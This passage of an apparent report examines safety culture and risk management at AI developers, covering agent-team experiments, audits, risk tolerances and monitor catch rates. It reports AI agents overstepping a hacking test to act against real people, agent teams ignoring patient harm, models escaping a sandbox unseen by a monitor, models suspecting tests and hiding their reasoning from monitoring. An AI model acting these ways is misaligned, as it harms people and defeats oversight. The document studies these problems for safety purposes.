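In the Indian study, survey scores improved while outcomes did not, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a company by its survey scores. However, four units may have been too few to detect a real fall in infections.

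A larger success came from a campaign in England from 2009 to 2011, which changed equipment and procedures as well as behaviour to prevent infections from catheters. Infection rates in adult critical care fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, though hospitals differed in how they detected and reported infections. It is unclear how much of the fall came from culture.

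*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, partly supports both sides of the argument about the hierarchy of controls. It found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or organisation are more effective than those aimed at individuals. It also found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, particularly when workers do not have to choose to use them. For example, replacing all of a hospital's old syringes with ones whose needles retract protects every nurse, while buying lifting equipment protects only the nurses who use it.

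### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Researchers can't yet repeat the safety climate studies on AI developers. They would need to compare about 130 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, and only a handful of companies build the strongest models. Teams of AI agents are much easier to study, because an experimenter can set up the same team repeatedly and change one thing about how it works.

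Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In their main task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445. The software therefore showed which goal the agents had put first.

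Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software missed roughly 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

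The researchers then tried to close the gap by reorganising the team, and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. Most of the changes have a familiar human counterpart.

| Change to the agent team | Human counterpart | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or the manager review each piece of work, with or without a focus on safety | Peer review | Did not close the gap |
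| Every coding agent is told that it is responsible for the safety of the whole system | "Safety is everyone's job" | Did not close the gap |
| Coding agents must take safety concerns to the manager | A reporting line | Did not close the gap |
| All agents share a group chat | Open discussion | Helped partly with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | A written policy | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
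| One coding agent becomes safety lead and may change any file | A named owner with authority | Helped with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | Both of the above | Most reliable |

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents. When the researchers controlled statistically for testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to four. Agents in teams kept to their assigned part and ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

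The explanation fit other tasks less well. In a second task, agents built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at three points, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than single agents. Combining a specification with a safety lead again worked best. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's teams above the level of a single agent. Most of the other models started with smaller gaps.

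An AI company can apply these results directly to its own teams of agents. It should also test each team as a whole, since how a model behaved on its own did not predict how badly its team would do. The results need confirming on other developers' models, because the study used only Claude and was supported by the fellowship programme of Claude's developer, Anthropic. A safety lead also has a price. In the sepsis task, catching more cases means treating more people, which costs the hospital more.

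For human organisations, the experiment is more a source of ideas than evidence. It shows how a problem can go unaddressed when each worker does exactly what they were asked. This is consistent with the advice to name an owner for each risk, and the theory of diffusion of responsibility came from experiments on human bystanders in the 1960s. But an agent has no salary to lose and no manager who decides on its promotion, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a safety lead's warning would cost her boss a bonus, or when she thinks she could lose her job for giving it.

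### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

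The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

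Koch and two co-authors (2026), who support whistleblowers in AI companies, give further details in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to Koch, the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord with the White House promising to cooperate with outside auditors or evaluators.

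Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and a researcher can raise valid concerns and still break a confidentiality rule. It would help to see the policies, the messages in question, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by employees who do not work on safety. If OpenAI would only have warned a salesperson who opened the wrong email, the researchers' account becomes more plausible, whereas dismissing the salesperson too would support OpenAI's account.

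Whoever is right, other employees will act on what they believe happened. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged people from disagreeing openly. If a company's staff would normally raise 200 concerns a year and now keep one in five to themselves, the board will see 160, and the drop might look like progress.

The worry about OpenAI is reasonable, but nobody knows how large this effect is in practice, even in medicine. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a review of 44 studies, found none that followed staff over time mainly to see whether their employer's response to an incident changed how often they reported problems or spoke up.

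A company can reduce employees' worry about talking to outside evaluators by agreeing in advance what they may say. It could also have someone independent review any plan to dismiss an employee who works with an evaluator. Without such protection, the employees who know most about the company's weaknesses will be the most careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Nuclear peer reviews and proof of safety

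Outsiders have long judged how nuclear power stations are run. At a government's request, the IAEA sends a team of experts, many from nuclear plants in other countries, who spend several weeks reading records, interviewing staff and watching them work. The agency visits again later to check what the plant has done about the team's findings, and it also offers separate assessments of safety culture. Watching staff work is useful because they can rehearse an interview more easily than their daily work. For example, a reviewer who sits in on a shift handover can see whether the incoming operator asks any questions.

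These reviews happen only by invitation, so a plant has time to prepare, and the IAEA cannot order it to change anything. Peer review would also be harder among AI developers, because an engineer from a rival company would learn things that her employer could use. Nuclear engineers from other countries rarely compete with the plants they visit.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring AI developers to give regulators evidence about their safety culture. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, and developers would have to prove that their risk was below it. The paper's illustrative figure is one in 100,000 for a major security threat from biological weapons made with AI. The proof would include technical evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, and operational evidence about information security, emergency response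 and safety culture.

Evidence about a developer's safety culture affects how far a regulator can trust its technical evidence, although no survey or interview can establish a probability of one in 100,000. Suppose a developer's tests put the risk at one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that somebody concealed a bad result and the risk is really one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 9,000, eleven times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of concealment, so more tests by the same people would barely reduce it, but finding out whether employees can safely report bad results might help.

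### Auditing a company's safety culture

Professional auditors could examine a company's safety culture without being its rivals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices. The audits would cover whole companies, including how they use models internally and how they make decisions about safety. Ratings based on published documents, such as the non-profit SaferAI's scores for company governance, cannot cover most of this.

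Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

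The proposal treats culture as slow to change. Auditors would examine it in depth from time to time, and again after a serious incident or a major release, but would monitor things like a model's settings continuously. The paper describes a scale from organisations driven by blame to those that actively look for safety problems. For example, if a coding agent nearly deletes a customer's database, managers at the blaming end ask which engineer gave it access, while managers at the other end ask how many other agents have the same access and thank whoever noticed the problem.

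Every company will claim to be near the better end, as the IAEA's advisers predicted nuclear operators would. An auditor therefore needs evidence that is difficult to produce on request, such as the possible examples in the table.

| What a company can easily show | What an auditor could check instead |
|---|---|
| A policy that lets any engineer stop an agent | How often junior engineers used it last year, and what happened to their careers |
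| A channel for reporting near misses | What share of the near misses in the system's logs anybody reported |
| A high score in a staff survey | Private interviews, including with people who have left |
| A statement that safety comes first | Launches that managers delayed, and warnings that they overruled |

An auditor can compare employees' reports with logs without relying on anyone's opinion. If the logs show that safeguards blocked 50 dangerous actions last month but employees reported only two, the auditor learns that most of them went unreported, which a survey would miss.

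Questions about recent events are also better than questions about values. In a field experiment on how supervisors talk about safety, Zohar and Polachek (2014) asked seven to nine workers under each supervisor about the messages they had recently received (*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*). An auditor could do the same at an AI company by asking a team what its manager last said about a deadline and a failed test. Staff can still coordinate their answers, and have more reason to if a contract or licence depends on the result.

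### Safety teams and outside auditors by January 2027

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors. In early December 2026, they agreed dates with the US government for carrying out the accord they had signed in September, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has promised | Due by |
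|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

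The five commitments follow much of the advice about organisations, since they create a team with a clear task, an outside check and a route to the board. But they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. The commitments also don't specify how much the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result, so a company could meet every deadline with an audit at the lowest of Brundage's levels.

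The companies will also choose the auditors, and presumably pay them. An auditor who earns $4 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years has $20 million to lose from an unwelcome report. Auditors in other industries face the same temptation, but a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. A firm that specialises in the strongest AI models may have six clients at most.

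Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on the other side. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the auditors of listed companies. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. For instance, all six companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it, so that a developer that disliked its report would have no contract to withdraw.

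## Can anyone tell when the risk has reached its target?

An outside auditor can confirm that a developer's risk is low enough only if someone has specified what level is low enough. The developer needs to know that level too, because it could always forbid one more task, add one more reviewer or delay a release by another month, and each of these has drawbacks. With a risk tolerance, the developer can know when it has done enough, as long as people can tell whether the system is within it. They often can for a coding agent that makes small mistakes every week, but they mostly cannot, at least by measurement, for a model that might cause a single catastrophe.

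### From a tolerance to a decision

Treating a risk until it meets a target takes five steps, and an organisation may repeat the last three many times.

1. **Set the tolerance.** The organisation or its regulator states the level of risk that the system must not exceed.
2. **Estimate the risk.** Engineers work out how often the system would do harm as it stands, and how badly, using tests, records of earlier use and expert judgement.
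3. **Treat the risk.** They restrict the system, add oversight, change the model or change how the organisation works.
4. **Estimate again.** They measure what the treatment achieved and look for new risks that it created.
5. **Decide.** If the residual risk is within the tolerance, the organisation can accept it. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds treatment and returns to step 4. If the risk is far below the tolerance, it may loosen a restriction to get some usefulness back. If no available treatment is enough, it stops.

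The tolerance should be set before the risk is estimated, because people who have seen the estimate will be tempted to choose a tolerance that the system meets. The estimates made before and after the risk-reduction measures should also use the same method, since switching to an easier test can look like a fall in risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went through much of this loop in 2026. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each test, and a review of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)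 that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Naming the conditions in advance made it harder to resume just because the pause had become inconvenient. But all three were tasks that AISI could complete without knowing how likely another incident was.

### Pairing a sign of danger with a safeguard

A company can't observe the probability of a catastrophe directly, so it has to measure other things instead. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, propose a scheme for choosing these measures in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations each month that get round the model's refusals.

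The scheme pairs each threshold for a sign of danger with a threshold for the safeguards. If the sign of danger reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they can't, the developer pauses development until they do. In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect the model against theft to "security level 3", to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

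Linking a test score to a sum of money requires a risk model, which breaks the route to harm into steps and estimates each one. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts for some of these estimates, for instance by asking which task an AI would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. They concede in a footnote that such links are still difficult to establish. This is a serious weakness, because without them there is no basis for pairing the 60% with the security level.

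Once a developer sets any two of the tolerance, the sign of danger and the strength of the safeguards, the third is determined. A developer can in principle respond to a more capable model by strengthening the safeguards, but Campos and colleagues write that in practice developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, and the main thing they can vary is how capable the model is. People who would rather limit capability than rely on supervision can use this as an argument.

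Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Engineers calculate this because no manufacturer could prove it with test flights. They partly use fault trees, which are diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The calculation depends on knowing how often the parts fail, and nobody has a comparable list of failure rates for the inside of a language model. AI regulators can therefore learn from aviation who could set a target and how strict it might be, but less about how to check whether it has been met.

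As a stopgap, Campos and colleagues would let developers describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Their illustrative limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That would permit such damage about once a decade, which few governments would accept.

### A worked example

The loop is easier to follow with small, frequent harms. Every figure in this example is invented except the two catch rates, which come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. An agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and five of them are harmful errors. The company tolerates 0.1 uncaught harmful errors a day, or one every ten days on average.

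| Treatment | Calculation | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 |
| Forbid the 10% of actions that cause 70% of the errors | 5 × 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Restriction plus human reviewers, who catch 13.6% | 1.5 × 0.864 | 1.30 |
| Restriction plus an automated checker, which catches 89% | 1.5 × 0.11 | 0.165 |

The restriction reduces the risk the most, but it stops the agent from doing a tenth of its work. Adding human reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers makes little difference after that. The checker reduces the risk substantially, but what remains is still 65% above the tolerance, so the company has to treat the risk further.

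The company can use the pairing that Campos and colleagues describe to calculate how much better its safeguards must be. With 1.5 errors a day and a tolerance of 0.1 a day, they must catch 93.3% of errors. If the company can't raise its catch rate above 89%, it has to cut the errors reaching the checker to about 0.9 a day. If its next model makes three errors a day on the same tasks, the required catch rate rises to 96.7%.

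The company could reach 0.9 errors by forbidding another 1,000 actions a day, if it can find 1,000 that cause 40% of the remaining errors. That leaves 0.099 uncaught errors, just inside the limit, but the margin is too small. Anthropic tested its checker on 1,053 commands, so the measured catch rate could be off by about two percentage points by chance. If the true rate were 87%, the company would have 0.117 uncaught errors and miss its target. Retraining that halved the model's errors would leave 0.0825 uncaught errors, or 0.0975 at the lower catch rate, so the company would meet its target at either rate. But it would then have a different model and would need to measure that model's errors again.

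It could also raise the tolerance to 0.2 and count the target as met. Sometimes that is reasonable, for instance when the errors turn out to do less harm than expected. Whoever set the tolerance should make that decision and give reasons, because a manager with a launch date will find raising the tolerance easier than reducing the risk.

### How long a clean record has to be

These figures are predictions. To test them, the company can run the treated system and count the harmful errors that get through. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb for tests with no failures, it needs 30 days without an uncaught harmful error to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target of 0.1. At 9,000 actions a day, that means 270,000 actions.

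The rule assumes that uncaught errors occur independently at an average rate of *r* a day. The chance of seeing none in *n* days is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

A system that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05 a day, half the limit, the chance of 30 clean days is 22%. At 0.01 a day, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to pass reliably and soon has to make its system several times safer than the tolerance requires.

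An error during the test doesn't have to end it. With one uncaught error, the company needs about 47 days in total to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 63. But the company must not discard the error and restart the count. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1 has a 5% chance of a clean month, but over a year of monthly attempts it has a 46% chance of at least one clean month. An auditor should therefore ask how many tests the company began, as well as the result of the last one.

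Uncaught errors are also hard to count, because nobody noticed them at the time. If only half ever come to light, 30 clean days show only that the rate is below 0.2, and the company needs 60 clean days instead. Spot checks add little, because even if the error rate were right at the limit, only three of the 270,000 actions would be harmful errors, and a random sample of 1,000 actions would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Looking for the damage, such as missing records or customers' complaints, is more useful.

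Days are not always the right unit, either. For Waymo's return to freeways, the count that mattered was closures passed.

The method does not work for rare catastrophes. To show that a disaster has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a developer would need about 30,000 years without one. One disaster-free year is almost no evidence that such a target has been met, so the developer has to argue from what the model can do and how its safeguards work.

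### What breaks the sum

Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates underestimates the number of uncaught errors when the safeguards tend to miss the same ones. If the company kept both the checker and the reviewers, this method would predict 0.143 uncaught errors a day. But Anthropic's testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through. If the company's reviewers caught errors at that rate, 0.157 a day would remain, so they would achieve less than half of the predicted improvement.

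Overlap in what safeguards miss matters more when the safeguards are strong. Adding a second checker that also catches 89% of errors could leave between 0.018 errors a day, if its misses were unrelated to the first checker's, and 0.165, if both missed the same errors. The company can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same planted errors and counting how many both miss.

A catch rate also depends on the errors used to measure it. In the stress test where the danger depended on what the user had permitted, Anthropic's checker missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. If a fifth of the agent's 1.5 daily errors were of this kind, a total of 0.375 errors a day would get through, nearly four times the tolerance.

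Treatments can create risks that the sum omits. The 1,000 forbidden actions a day contained 3.5 harmful errors. If employees send a tenth of that work through personal chatbot accounts, with the same error rate, they add 0.35 harmful errors a day with no checker. A company that assessed only the approved agent would record 0.165 harmful errors a day when the real figure was 0.515, and would count the restriction as a complete success.

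Models also change, and if the developer updates the model every three weeks, no version will complete a 30-day test. Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so discarding the old record after every update would be too strict, but somebody has to check how much each update changed. Planted errors can give a new estimate of the checker's catch rate within days, but they don't show how many errors the new model makes or whether it makes them in new ways.

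A new model can make an unchanged safeguard less effective. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but had no access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

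The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a developer that had measured the monitor on last year's models would have greatly overestimated how well it would catch this one.

### Models that suspect a test

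Steps 2 and 4 of the loop depend on a system behaving in tests as it does in use, which is now doubtful for the strongest models. In AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, but the tester cannot easily tell. If a model behaves perfectly in 10,000 runs, then by the rule of three its rate of bad behaviour is below about 1 in 3,300. But if it wondered about a test in 96% of those runs, a cautious assessor might count only the other 400, which support a limit of only about 1 in 130. Discarding 96% of the evidence is probably too harsh, but nobody knows how much of it to keep. Even the 400 may include runs in which the model suspected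 a test without writing that down.

Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in these tests managed problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on AISI's work, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

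Test awareness matters little in the worked example. An agent that misreads an instruction will misread it whether or not it suspects a test, and the company can count errors in real work. The problem is worst for deliberate deception with severe consequences, where testers can't wait for real cases. They can make their tests look more like ordinary work, for example by copying real tasks, but a more perceptive model may recognize the improved tests too.

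### When to estimate again

An estimate applies to one system, in one use, at one time. The organisation should list in advance the events that will make it repeat the estimate, because during a busy month each event will seem too small to bother with. A list for the company with the agent might look like this.

| Event | What it could change |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model, or gives it new tools | How many errors it makes, and of what kind |
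| The agent gets new tasks, users or permissions | How many errors it makes and how much damage they do |
| The amount of work grows | Errors a day: at 18,000 actions, the 0.165 becomes 0.33 |
| Somebody changes a safeguard or finds that it was not working | The catch rate, including in past estimates |
| Reviewers or the checker catch fewer planted errors | The catch rate |
| The company, or another user of the model, has an incident or a near miss | The list of things that can go wrong |
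| Attackers find a new method | How often somebody tries to misuse the agent |
| Six months pass without any of these | Whatever nobody noticed |

Campos and colleagues propose that developers repeat their tests of a model's abilities both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training grows by a set amount. They want the fixed intervals because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its training ends, such as better instructions or extra tools, and these can make it more dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed.

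Safeguards can stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The company retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It was right to do so, but companies should also keep testing that their filters are running, because Anthropic's estimate for those months rested partly on protection that was missing.

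A suspicion is enough reason for the company to tighten limits, because a false alarm means only some lost work. The company needs more evidence to loosen them. If the agent in the example got all its forbidden tasks back, the checker would miss 0.55 errors a day, so the company would do better to return the safest few tasks first and watch what happens.

### What companies commit themselves to

Few developers have published enough for an outsider to follow this loop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria based on the scheme of Campos and colleagues. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

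Every company scored under 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two honest people could disagree about whether a model had crossed them. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk. If they all do this, their standards can fall together without any company breaking its own rule.

The frameworks are also vague about the decision at the end of the loop. Under most of them, the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. This vagueness matters in California because SB 53 penalises large developers for violating their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

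A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to missing science. Missing science still explains some of it, since even this company would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance, where developers can copy banks and airlines.

SaferAI marked the companies against its own scheme, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers, so a low score partly reflects how a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which rewrote its own in February 2026. The finding on tolerances is the most robust, because anyone can check whether a document gives a number.

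### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than its framework by publishing long risk reports and inviting outsiders to review them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe unknown faults are very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of what remains. Its listed limitations include that the models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as they grow.

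In October, the non-profit evaluator METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found that Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

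The second estimate in the loop could therefore come out as "low" whether or not the risk was low. An agreement based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve, while one based on good safeguards might last longer. The review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and examples that appeared only in the internal version lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

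METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the February report's claim that a catastrophe from models automating research was very unlikely. METR agreed with the claim, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

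Better access has since made METR's reviews more informative for METR, but not always for its readers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is of little use as a warning if the company and its reviewer can disagree about whether the same models have passed it.

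A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public has to take those conclusions largely on trust. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

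### The case against numerical targets

Critics of numerical targets can argue that if a well-informed evaluator and the developer can't agree on whether a model has passed a threshold, a figure such as "1% a year" only makes a guess look like a measurement. Managers may then trust the figure more than they would trust the same guess in words.

Measuring work against a number can also distort the work. If a manager's bonus depends on keeping uncaught errors below 0.1 a day, she has a reason to classify the next error as harmless. And a system can meet an average target even if nearly all its errors affect one group of customers.

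Developers also say they need room to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in which a critic attacked Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. A threshold that seemed prudent in 2024 may well measure the wrong thing now.

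Campos and colleagues reply that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one. It accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards and releases the model, but outsiders can't see what that level is. Stating the level doesn't improve the risk estimate, but it lets other people object to the level and notice if the developer later weakens it. A company that changes a published figure from 0.1 to 0.2 will have to explain why, whereas the meaning of "acceptable" can change without anyone editing the document.

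Numbers also show where an estimate is weakest. In the worked example, the company might report between 0.1 and 0.4 uncaught errors a day and explain that most of the uncertainty comes from actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. An auditor would then know what to test next. The distortions can be partly corrected by having somebody outside the manager's team classify the errors and by reporting errors separately for each group of customers.

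This reply is convincing for harms that happen often enough to be counted. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the figure can only summarise people's judgement, however precisely it is stated. A developer could still give a rough range, along with conditions that outsiders can check. For example, before anyone runs a test, it could publish the result at which it will stop a release. This would tell outsiders more than a rating in words, because a reader who learns only that a risk has gone from "very low" to "low" cannot tell whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.
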